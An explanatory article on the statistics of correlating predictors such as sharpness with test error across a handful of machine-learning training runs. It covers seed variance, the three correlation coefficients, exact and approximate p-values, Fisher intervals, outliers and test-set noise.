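# Correlation Tests Across Few Training Runs in Machine Learning

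## Training runs, correlation coefficients and p-values

A correlation test across training runs assesses whether a quantity that varies between trained models is correlated with the number of mistakes they make. Researchers test many such quantities, called predictors, including the sharpness of the solution (how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly), the size of the weights, and a score for the quality of the model's internal representations. They usually report a correlation coefficient and a p-value. The sample is usually small because each independent data point can require training a model from start to finish. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) puts the typical number of runs in studies of model performance at three to ten.

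### Why two runs of one configuration differ

A run is one complete training of a model. Its configuration is everything that defines the training procedure except the random choices, including the architecture, the data, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Most of the random choices come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number used to start it. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the random crops and flips of images, and which units dropout switches off at each step. Runs with the same configuration but different seeds produce different models, usually with different errors.

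Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness. Accuracy was around 90 per cent, and its standard deviation across runs was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points whether they varied one source or all of them together. To find out why, they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. Three epochs later, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points, though the two runs finished at 90.12 and 90.0 per cent. Training amplifies even a difference this small, so the source of randomness hardly affects how much the results vary.

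The same is roughly true of a small language model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. It is not true of the image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026), where the random noise that training adds at each step reproduced 77 per cent of the full spread in image quality on its own, compared with 67 per cent for the initial weights and 51 per cent for data order.

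Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. In *The FID Lottery*, 24 retrainings with every seed held constant still produced different networks, whose weights typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to allow for this variation, since exact repeatability on graphics processors is often impractical.

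A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through one run, so saving more checkpoints does not increase the number of runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes two public collections of networks. One contains 1,000 runs of a single configuration, each with a different seed and a checkpoint saved after every epoch. The other contains 128 configurations with 10 seeds each.

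Test-set error is the share of examples in a finite test set that a model gets wrong, so 520 wrong answers on 10,000 images is an error of 5.2 per cent. It estimates the distribution-wise error, which is the error rate on the whole population from which the test set came. For a common small network on CIFAR-10, Coakley and Gundersen found a mean accuracy of 91.19 per cent over 100 seeds, with the best and worst runs 1.18 percentage points apart. A predictor that works across seeds has to account for differences of that size. The effect of the seed can also depend heavily on the test set. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), seeds made almost no difference to accuracy on data resembling the training set, but on different data they often changed accuracy by ten points or more, and in the extreme case by over ninety.

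### Across seeds, across configurations, across checkpoints

Papers use the word "correlation" for three different comparisons.

When a correlation is computed across seeds, each data point is a separate run of the same configuration. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used an unusually large number of seeds, 278, for pretraining, the long first phase of training. Final pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41 with how well the models generalised after fine-tuning, a shorter second phase on a narrower task, so models with lower loss tended to generalise better.

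Across configurations, the researcher changes a setting between runs. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) concerns an optimiser that steers training towards flat solutions, and a setting of it called the perturbation radius. The experiment comprised 900 models. For each combination of architecture, batch size and learning rate there were 18 of them, one per radius, and each correlation between radius and sharpness rests on those 18. (The outcome here is sharpness, where other studies have error, but the design is the common one.)

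In a correlation across checkpoints, all the data points come from one training run. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored 30 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B on how widely each spreads the internal vectors of task-relevant words. The score correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on mathematics problems and at 0.95 with success at writing code. The p-values were below 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁵, which is very small for an experiment with one training run. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) takes a more careful approach, computing a correlation across each run's checkpoints and then averaging the correlations over runs.

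Comparisons across batch sizes, optimisers and seeds can give different results for the same pair of quantities. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. Larger batches gave sharper solutions and wider gaps. Across optimisers, on larger networks, the correlation had the opposite sign but was not distinguishable from zero. Across 20 seeds of one configuration there was no correlation, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one, because 20 runs would often miss it. A claim that sharpness correlates with generalisation is therefore incomplete without a description of what varied between the models.

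### Three coefficients, worked by hand

In an invented example, five training runs have predictor values of 1 to 5 and test errors of 5.0, 5.2, 5.1, 5.4 and 5.6 per cent, in that order. The mean predictor value is 3 and the mean error is 5.26 per cent.

| Run | Predictor x | Error y (%) | x − 3 | y − 5.26 | Product | Rank of x | Rank of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | −2 | −0.26 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
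| 2 | 2 | 5.2 | −1 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 5 | 5 |

**Pearson r** measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the two means,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The products in the table add up to 1.40, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the predictor and 0.232 for the error. So r = 1.40 / √(10 × 0.232) = 1.40 / 1.523 = 0.92. The value of r can range from −1 (a perfect falling line) to +1 (a perfect rising line). It does not depend on how steep the line is, so if every error difference were ten times as large, r would still be 0.92.

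**Spearman r_s** is Pearson r applied to the ranks. When no two values tie, it reduces to a formula in dᵢ, the difference between the two ranks of run i:

r_s = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of runs. The ranks differ only for runs 2 and 3, by one place each, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and r_s = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

**Kendall τ** works on pairs of runs. A pair is concordant if the run with the higher predictor value also has the higher error, and discordant if it has the lower one. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) writes the coefficient as a sum of signs over all pairs, which without ties amounts to

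τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Five runs make ten pairs. Runs 2 and 3 form the only discordant pair, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Kendall τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman r_s on the same data, so τ = 0.8 here does not indicate a weaker relationship than r_s = 0.9. When values tie, as test errors on a small test set often do, both rank coefficients need a corrected formula, which statistical software supplies.

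The choice between Pearson and the rank coefficients depends on what the researcher wants to detect. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) uses Spearman because a representation score and accuracy may not be linearly related. Ranks also do not change when a variable is rescaled. The predictor in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) is the number of abrupt transitions during training, which depends on a detection threshold. Changing the threshold would leave Spearman unchanged as long as the experiments stayed in the same order. In that paper the two coefficients agreed fairly well, at −0.84 and −0.78 over 30 experiments on CIFAR-10, and −0.87 and −0.75 over 15 on the harder CIFAR-100.

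The three coefficients can disagree. Suppose the fifth invented run had gone badly and finished at 7.6 per cent. The order of the runs is unchanged, so r_s and τ stay at 0.9 and 0.8, but r drops to 0.78 because the points no longer lie near a line. Pearson can also be higher than the rank coefficients. Over five checkpoints in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), one measure of representation quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with performance on a visual question-answering benchmark and a Spearman correlation of only 0.20. One checkpoint far from the other four can produce such a gap. The paper sensibly treats the two figures as descriptive and draws no formal conclusion. The coefficients can disagree with more data too. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports all three for sharpness against error over 24 trained systems, and on one test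 set Pearson is low while the two rank coefficients are moderate. When the coefficients differ, a scatter plot will generally show why, and Krishnamachari advises drawing it before computing anything.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Five runs are a sample, so five more with new seeds would give another coefficient. An unlimited number of runs would give the true correlation, written ρ (many papers instead use this letter for Spearman's coefficient). The null hypothesis is that the predictor and the error have no relationship, in which case ρ is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. This normally includes both positive and negative correlations, unless the researcher committed to one direction before seeing the data.

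A p-value can be computed by shuffling the five errors among the five predictor values. If the two quantities are unrelated, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, and the p-value is the share of orders whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value for Pearson r more often comes from a formula that assumes normally distributed data. For the invented runs, that formula gives about 0.03, while shuffling gives about 0.08 for either rank coefficient.

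By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions are met, that happens at most about one time in twenty. A p-value just below 0.05 is barely stronger evidence than one just above it. Coakley and Gundersen tested whether average error correlated with the spread of results across seeds, using 28 pairings of an image model with a data set. Pearson's r was 0.21 (p = 0.29), and Spearman's correlation was 0.375 (p = 0.049). They could have claimed a significant finding by reporting only Spearman's, but they reported both, corrected for the number of tests, and concluded that the data did not establish a relationship.

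The chance that a statistically significant relationship is false depends on how plausible the relationship was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that this chance is 5 per cent. If 10 of 100 candidate predictors really relate to error, and the tests detect half of those, five real relationships come out significant. At a threshold of 0.05, so do four or five of the 90 useless predictors. Nearly half of the significant findings are then false, although every one of them has p < 0.05. A real relationship can also produce a large p-value when there are too few runs, so a large p-value does not prove that there is no relationship.

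The p-value also does not measure the strength of a correlation, because it depends on the number of runs as well as on the coefficient. The correlation of −0.41 in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* is modest, and a straight line accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance. But over 278 independent runs, a coefficient of that size has a p-value below one in a billion. The five invented runs have a much larger p-value, even though their correlation is far stronger.

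A correlation coefficient or p-value does not by itself show that changing the predictor would change the error, a caveat that *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* attaches to its own correlations. Testing the causal claim takes an intervention. Li and colleagues trained a small language model with an extra penalty that squeezed its internal representations together. After 1,000 steps, at the best of three learning rates, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 101.7, against 83.0 without the penalty. This is better evidence than the checkpoint correlations, though the penalty also competes with the training objective and might raise perplexity for that reason alone. When they instead pushed representations apart, perplexity fell, which is harder to explain by competition with the training objective.

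Even a correctly computed p-value can mislead. With too few runs, only very strong sample correlations reach significance, so the significant ones tend to exaggerate the true correlation. Measurement noise, including sampling error from a finite test set, makes the computed correlation differ from the one between the underlying quantities. Dependent observations, such as neighbouring checkpoints, inflate the apparent sample size and can make p far too small. Running many tests will produce some small p-values even where no relationship exists. A common cause, such as a learning rate that affects both the predictor and the error, can produce a strong, repeatable correlation between them even if neither influences the other.

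## How strong a correlation chance produces with few runs

When a predictor is unrelated to the error, five training runs will still give a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.5 about 39 per cent of the time. With three runs the figure is 67 per cent. To judge an observed correlation, a researcher therefore needs the null distribution of r, which is the spread of coefficients that chance produces when the two quantities are unrelated. For normally distributed data, an exact formula for this distribution has been known for more than a century.

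### From Student's guess to Fisher's proof

In 1907 R. H. Hooker correlated the weather with crop yields over 21 years of English farming and took 0.50 as the limit of significance. A member of the audience asked how far anyone could trust coefficients from so few cases, and nobody had a general answer. Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, looked for one by experiment. (Student was the pen name of W. S. Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery.)

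The raw material was a table of the height and left middle finger length of 3,000 criminals, from which Student drew 750 samples of four men. To get unrelated quantities, Student paired the heights in one sample with the finger lengths in the next. The 750 coefficients were spread almost evenly between −1 and +1, so with four observations a correlation near 0.95 was about as common as one near zero. From this flat distribution Student guessed a general rule for n observations:

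density of r ∝ (1 − r²)^((n−4)/2)

At n = 4 the exponent is zero, so the curve is flat. The guess also fitted a second experiment with samples of eight, where the standard deviation of r was 0.373 and the formula gives 0.378. For Hooker's 21 years, the formula gives a chance of about one in 50 that a coefficient falls beyond ±0.50, so Hooker's limit was reasonable.

In 1915, Fisher proved Student's formula for unrelated quantities in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*, calling it "absolutely correct". His argument is geometric. Subtracting the mean from the errors of n runs gives n numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow. Because these numbers add up to zero, the arrow lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The predictor's values give a second arrow in the same way, and Pearson r is the cosine of the angle between the two. If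 the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the predictor, the error arrow is equally likely to point in any direction in that space, so r is distributed like the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one.

With three runs, the arrows lie in a plane. Their cosine is above 0.9 when the angle between them is less than 25.8 degrees, and below −0.9 when they are within 25.8 degrees of pointing in opposite directions. These directions cover 103 of the 360 degrees, or 29 per cent. The cosine changes slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so many directions give values near ±1 and the distribution of the cosine is U-shaped.

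With four runs, the arrows lie in three-dimensional space, and the error arrow ends at a random point on a sphere. Archimedes showed that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so every value of r is equally likely. This is Student's flat distribution, and it gives exactly a 10 per cent chance that r falls beyond ±0.9.

In general, the directions that give a particular r form a ring of radius √(1 − r²). The ring's size grows as that radius to the power n − 3, and its width is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²). Multiplying the two gives Student's formula. At n = 5 it is a semi-ellipse,

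f(r) = (2/π) √(1 − r²)

and the chance of going beyond ±0.9 falls to 3.7 per cent. At n = 6 the curve is a parabola and the chance is 1.5 per cent. With more runs the curve approaches a narrow bell shape, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1).

Only one of the two quantities has to be normally distributed. If the error arrow points in a random direction, its angle to the predictor arrow has the same distribution for any predictor values that are not all equal.

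Komaroff (2025), in *Statistical and Substantive Significance of Pearson Bivariate Correlation Coefficients*, found the same spread in a simulation. He generated 100 columns of unrelated normal random numbers and correlated every column with every other, which gives 4,950 coefficients for each sample size. With five observations per column, the standard deviation of r was 0.498, and 87.1 per cent of the coefficients were at least 0.1 in size, enough to count as an effect by a common convention in psychology. Only 245, about 5 per cent, were statistically significant, as intended. Komaroff reasonably takes this as evidence that a significance test is useful with small samples, because it screens out most of the spurious effects. But with five runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant, so any false positive will look like a very strong relationship.

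### The t test and its critical values

Software usually obtains the p-value for Pearson r by converting it to a t statistic:

t = r √( (n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

If the null hypothesis is true and the errors are normal, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The conversion adds no assumptions. It turns Student's formula for r into a distribution that already had tables. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, points out that this test is identical to testing whether the slope of a fitted straight line differs from zero, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same test twice.

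The 5 per cent critical value is the size r must reach for p to be 0.05. At n = 4, all values of r from −1 to 1 are equally likely by chance, so the outermost 5 per cent lies beyond ±0.95. At n = 3, the angle whose cosine is r must be within 4.5 degrees of 0 or 180, so the critical value is cos 4.5°, or 0.997. The critical values below come from the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, which lists them by degrees of freedom. The chances in the second column follow from Student's formula.

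| Runs (n) | Chance of r beyond ±0.5 if unrelated | 5% critical value | 1% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.878 | 0.959 |
| 6 | 31% | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.632 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.444 | 0.561 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 0.361 | 0.463 |

These values apply to a single correlation chosen in advance and calculated from n independent observations. A researcher who searches through many predictors needs stricter values. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.79 over five checkpoints, which would be below the 0.878 threshold for five observations even if the checkpoints were independent. Unrelated quantities produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.79 in 11 per cent of samples of five.

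Before these tables existed, researchers divided r by an approximate standard error, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), and treated the result as normally distributed. Fisher's textbook gives an example in which this method is badly wrong. Over 20 years, the wheat yield of eastern England had a correlation of −0.629 with autumn rainfall. The approximation gives a p-value of about 0.000006, while the exact test gives about 0.003. The correlation is significant either way, but the approximate p-value is about 500 times too small.

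Fisher inferred from this that a small sample does not by itself invalidate a conclusion, because an exact p-value already accounts for the number of observations. If the test's assumptions hold and the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.03 or lower is no more likely with five runs than with fifty. But with a small sample, the test misses most real relationships. Its assumptions also matter more, because a handful of runs provides almost no way to check them.

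### Exact tests that count orders

A permutation test, the shuffling method from the previous section, does not require normally distributed data. With n runs, there are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) ways to pair the errors with the predictor values, and all are equally likely if the two are unrelated.

This puts a floor under the p-value. For a rank coefficient without ties, only two orders are as extreme as possible, one in which the rankings agree perfectly and one in which they are exactly reversed. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/n!:

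- 2/6 = 0.333 with three runs
- 2/24 = 0.083 with four
- 2/120 = 0.017 with five
- 2/720 = 0.003 with six

With four runs, a two-sided Spearman or Kendall test cannot reach significance at the 5 per cent level, even if the predictor ranks the runs perfectly. A researcher who chose a direction before seeing the data can use a one-sided test, for which the smallest possible p-value with four runs is 1/24, or about 0.042.

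With five runs, only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Swapping two neighbouring ranks raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.083, and no value in between is possible, so the test's actual false-positive rate is 1.7 per cent. With six runs, a Spearman coefficient of 0.886 is significant (p = 0.033), and so is a Kendall coefficient of 0.867, which allows one discordant pair out of 15 (p = 0.017).

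Software can report p-values smaller than the exact test allows for a given number of runs. The Python library SciPy computes its standard Spearman p-value by putting r_s into the t formula, as though it were a Pearson coefficient from normal data. For a perfect rank correlation, the denominator 1 − r_s² is zero, so t is infinite and the reported p-value is zero, even with four runs, where the exact value is 0.083. SciPy's documentation describes this p-value as accurate only for samples of more than 500 observations and recommends a permutation test for smaller ones. In its example with six observations, the approximate p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103.

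The approximate p-value is sometimes close to the exact one. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* gives an example using measurements of two compounds in seven human livers, with r_s = 0.70. The one-sided p-value is 0.040 by the approximation and 0.046 by counting all 5,040 pairings. Both are below 0.05, but with a slightly weaker correlation, the two p-values could have fallen on opposite sides of that threshold.

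The statistical language R does better by default. According to the R Project's *cor.test* documentation, Kendall p-values are exact for fewer than 50 pairs without ties, and Spearman p-values are exact for fewer than ten. From ten pairs upwards, the Spearman function uses a series approximation even when the user asks for an exact result. Simcha (2009) reported in *cor.test(method = spearman, exact = TRUE) not exact* that R gave a one-sided p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ten perfectly ranked pairs. Only one of the 10! possible orders is that extreme in the chosen direction, so the correct value is 1/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Both values support the same conclusion, but no exact p-value for ten pairs can be below 1/10!, so R's result must be an approximation.

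The usual formulas for exact rank p-values do not cover ties. SciPy's *Kendall’s tau test* has an example in which the approximate and exact p-values differ markedly in a small sample with ties. Counting pairings still works if the researcher recomputes the tie-corrected coefficient for each one, but ties raise the smallest possible p-value. If two of five runs have the same error, swapping them changes nothing, so four of the 120 pairings are as extreme as possible and the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.033.

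### One data set, several p-values

The five invented runs from the previous section had predictor values of 1 to 5 and errors of 5.0, 5.2, 5.1, 5.4 and 5.6 per cent. Their Pearson correlation was 0.919, so

t = 0.919 × √(3 / 0.155) = 4.04

With three degrees of freedom, p = 0.027.

For Spearman, the observed order differs from a perfect ranking by one swap of neighbours. Only the perfect order and the four orders with one such swap are at least that close to perfect. Their five reversals are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 10/120 = 0.083. The same ten orders have a Kendall coefficient of at least 0.8 in absolute value, so the p-value is the same.

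One can also permute the actual errors and compute Pearson r for each order. The two smallest gaps between errors are both 0.1 points, from 5.0 to 5.1 and from 5.1 to 5.2. Starting from sorted order, swapping the runs on either side of one of those gaps gives r = 0.919, the observed value. Swapping across a wider gap gives a lower r. The sorted order and these two swaps make three orders with r of at least 0.919. Counting their mirror images, 6 of the 120 orders have a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, so p = 6/120 = 0.050.

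| Method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| Pearson r, t test | 0.027 |
| Spearman r_s, t approximation | 0.037 |
| Pearson r, all 120 orders | 0.050 |
| Spearman r_s, all 120 orders | 0.083 |
| Kendall τ, all 120 orders | 0.083 |

The exact calculations are all correct. The t test compares the observed r with every sample that a normal population could produce, so its p-value can take any value between 0 and 1. The permutation tests compare it only with rearrangements of the five observed errors, so their p-values change in steps of at least 1/60. The rank tests also ignore the sizes of the gaps between errors, so they treat a swap between 5.1 and 5.2 like one between 5.4 and 5.6. The t test gives a smaller p-value because it assumes a normal population, which five runs cannot confirm. The 0.037 in the second row, however, is a poor approximation to the exact value of 0.083.

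A researcher who tries all of these tests and reports the smallest p-value has a false-positive rate above 5 per cent, so the researcher has to choose the test before seeing the data. If the researcher had predicted a positive correlation in advance, the one-sided rank tests would have given p = 5/120 = 0.042. Evidence is weak when its significance depends on such choices, and the remedy is more runs.

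### The Fisher interval

A p-value tests only whether the true correlation ρ is zero, while a confidence interval gives a range of values of ρ compatible with the data. The interval is awkward to build because the distribution of r is lopsided when ρ is not zero. Student also drew samples of four from the criminals' real pairs of measurements, whose true correlation was 0.66. The sample coefficients averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.47, and about one in seven was zero or negative.

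Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

Fisher's z-transformation leaves small correlations almost unchanged and spreads out those near ±1. On the new scale, the sampling distribution is close to normal, and its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is. A 95 per cent confidence interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), with both ends converted back to correlations.

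For the five runs, z = 1.583 and the standard error is 1/√2 = 0.707. The interval on the z scale is 1.583 ± 1.386, or 0.198 to 2.969, which converts to correlations from 0.195 to 0.995. The five runs are therefore compatible with a true correlation of 0.2, which would make the predictor nearly useless, and with one of 0.99, which would make it almost a substitute for measuring the error. The same sample correlation would give an interval from 0.69 to 0.98 with ten runs and from 0.84 to 0.96 with thirty. With three runs the standard error is infinite and there is no interval, so R requires at least four pairs to compute one.

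The interval excludes zero, which agrees with the t test but not with the rank tests. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the t test's result, because both methods depend on the same assumption of normality.

The z scale also allows a comparison of two correlations. In an example from Fisher's textbook, a sample of 20 pairs has a correlation of 0.6 and a separate sample of 25 pairs has one of 0.8. The difference in z is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.32, which is too small to show that the true correlations differ. Claims that one predictor of error beats another often rest on smaller gaps and fewer runs. If both predictors come from the same runs, the two coefficients are not independent and the comparison needs a different formula, but the gap between them can still be due to chance.

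### One outlying run

Suppose four runs have predictor values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 5.1, 5.3, 5.0 and 5.2 per cent. Their correlation is exactly zero. A fifth run goes badly wrong, with a predictor value of 12 and an error of 8.0 per cent. Pearson r over all five is now 0.96, and the t test gives p = 0.008.

The permutation test on the same coefficient gives p = 13/120 = 0.11. Whenever the predictor value of 12 is paired with the error of 8.0, r is close to its observed value, however the other four runs are paired. This happens in a fifth of all orders, and in about half of those r is at least as high as observed. Spearman's coefficient is 0.5, with an exact p-value of 0.45. It is positive because the bad run still ranks highest on both quantities, but it does not depend on how far that run is from the others.

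The t test fails here because a normal population would hardly ever produce four runs within 0.3 points of each other and a fifth almost 3 points away. An outlier can also hide a relationship. Moving the last of the original five runs to 7.6 per cent, as in the previous section, raises the t test's p-value from 0.027 to 0.12.

Researchers in text generation have met this problem repeatedly. They judge an automatic metric by how well its scores for systems such as machine translators correlate with human ratings, with each system contributing one data point. Wei and Jia (2021) explain in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, drawing on earlier work by Mathur and colleagues, that systems with very high or very low scores can inflate Pearson r arbitrarily, and that such systems are often present. One very poor translator is enough, because people and any sensible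 metric both give it a low score. The resulting high correlation is little evidence of whether the metric can separate the good systems, which is what its users need.

Wei and Jia favour a different measure, which Mathur and colleagues had proposed. It is how often the metric scores the better of two systems higher. Like Kendall τ, it counts pairs in the right order, so an extreme system can affect only the pairs it belongs to. For training runs, the equivalent is how often the run with the higher predictor value has the higher error. In the example with the bad run, this happens in seven pairs out of ten, and in three out of six when that run is removed.

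A simple check is to leave out each run in turn and recompute the coefficient. If r drops from 0.96 to zero without the one failed run, the data include only one observation of failed training and no evidence of a relationship among successful runs. This does not justify deleting the failed run, because the predictor may be meant to detect failures. In that case, the study needs several failed runs.

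### How much normality matters

Researchers disagree about whether normality matters when no run is obviously extreme. Some advise checking for outliers and for independence between observations, and mostly ignoring the other textbook assumptions of linearity, normality and constant spread. They cite simulations in which violating these assumptions barely changed the false-positive rate. They also argue that unfamiliar methods make a paper harder to read, and that computing Spearman's correlation alongside Pearson's is enough to reveal a result that depends on one or two points.

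Critics accept that Pearson r is a meaningful measure of linear association for any two quantities with finite variance, but they argue that the usual p-values and intervals may not be valid, because the variance of r depends on how often both quantities are extreme at the same time. They say the reassuring simulations concern two fully independent quantities, the one case in which the large-sample variance of r is the same for every distribution.

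The mathematics supports the critics. When the true correlation ρ is zero, the variance of the sample correlation r in large samples is the average of x²y² divided by n, where x and y are the two quantities measured from their means in units of their standard deviations. If x and y are independent, that average is 1 and the standard test works. But two quantities can have zero correlation without being independent. For example, unstable training runs might scatter widely on both the predictor and the error, in no consistent direction. Extreme values would then occur together, and the average would exceed 1. It is 3 for the bivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed model of this kind. The true standard error is then √3 ≈ 1.73 times the assumed one, and a nominal 5 per cent test rejects ρ = 0 about 26 per cent of the time. Under the same model, a nominal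 95 per cent Fisher interval contains the true correlation only about 74 per cent of the time. More runs do not help, since these are the large-sample rates.

Part of the dispute is therefore about the purpose of the test. Researchers can largely accept the relaxed advice when testing whether the predictor and the error are related at all, because the null hypothesis is that they are independent, but not when they want an interval for the strength of the correlation. Defenders of the relaxed view grant that skewness and heavy tails affect correlation p-values, but say they mainly had comparisons of group averages in mind. They suggest Spearman's correlation as an easy fix. It limits the influence of extreme runs, but it measures agreement in ranking rather than linear association, and its exact p-value also tests independence.

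The critics recommend the bootstrap instead. The researcher draws n runs from the observed n with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes r. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The method doesn't assume normality and is a reasonable choice with a few dozen runs, but it fails with five. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, 300 contain only two different runs, and r is then exactly +1 or −1 because two points always lie on a line. Another five draws contain the same run five times, which leaves r undefined.

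For the five invented runs, r equals +1 in 270 bootstrap draws, or 8.6 per cent. Because this exceeds 2.5 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is exactly 1, although the five points do not lie on a line. The lower end is 0.40. The bootstrap interval is narrower than the Fisher interval of 0.195 to 0.995 and requires one fewer assumption. Its apparent precision is an artefact, because resampling only reuses the five runs and gives no information about how different a sixth might be.

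## How much of the error difference between seeds is real

Two runs of one configuration can differ in test-set error because one model is better on the whole population of examples, or because it happened to do well on the examples in the test set. The two contributions to the variance approximately add up:

variance of test-set error ≈ variance of distribution-wise error + noise from the finite test set

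A predictor such as sharpness describes the model, so it can account for real differences in quality but generally not for luck on a test set of 10,000 images. For image classifiers trained to convergence, nearly all of the variance in test error between seeds is luck of this kind. Even a perfect measure of real quality would therefore correlate only weakly with test error across seeds.

A seed's luck on a test set is repeatable, because a trained classifier gives the same answers each time it sees the same images. That luck counts as noise only when the claim concerns new images. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two architectures for agents in a grid world, separates four sources of variance: some seeds are better overall, some maps are harder for every agent, some seeds do better on particular maps, and the same agent can get different results on the same map. Luck on a test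 set corresponds to the third source, with images in place of maps.

### Lucky seeds on new data

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 seeds and found accuracies from 89.01 to 90.83 per cent. The spread stayed the same after training had converged, and Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". The wide range is weak evidence for this, because 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation (0.23 points) typically span about 1.8 points, whatever causes the variation.

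Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether seeds that give high accuracy on one set of test images also do so on another. The experiment used a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs). Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and compared each network's accuracy on the two.

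After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy on the full test set was 0.56 points, and networks that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and this relationship had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Le and Cao (2026) give the correlation between the halves as 0.031 in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. Retraining many times and keeping the best network would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images, although the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

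### Independent errors

Jordan then asked whether the same holds for single images. Each test image i has its own error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that get it wrong. If an error on one image makes errors on other images neither more nor less likely, a network's test-set error behaves like the average of N coin flips, each with its own bias, where N is the number of test images:

predicted variance = (1/N²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

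In one pair of test images, 36.2 per cent of the 64-epoch networks classified the first correctly and 60.7 per cent classified the second correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97 per cent of the networks would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Among roughly 50 million pairs, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 per cent, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess is what real differences between networks contribute. Jordan proved that this gives an unbiased estimate:

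distribution-wise variance = N/(N − 1) × (observed variance − predicted variance)

The rounded figures give 0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.0012, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.034 per cent, close to the reported 0.033. The distribution-wise variance is about one-twentieth of the test-set variance, and only a very large experiment could have shown this. With 60,000 runs, the observed standard deviation is accurate to about 0.0004 points, so the 0.004 gap between 0.149 and 0.145 is clear. With 100 runs, it would be accurate only to about 0.01, and the estimated distribution-wise variance could easily have come out negative.

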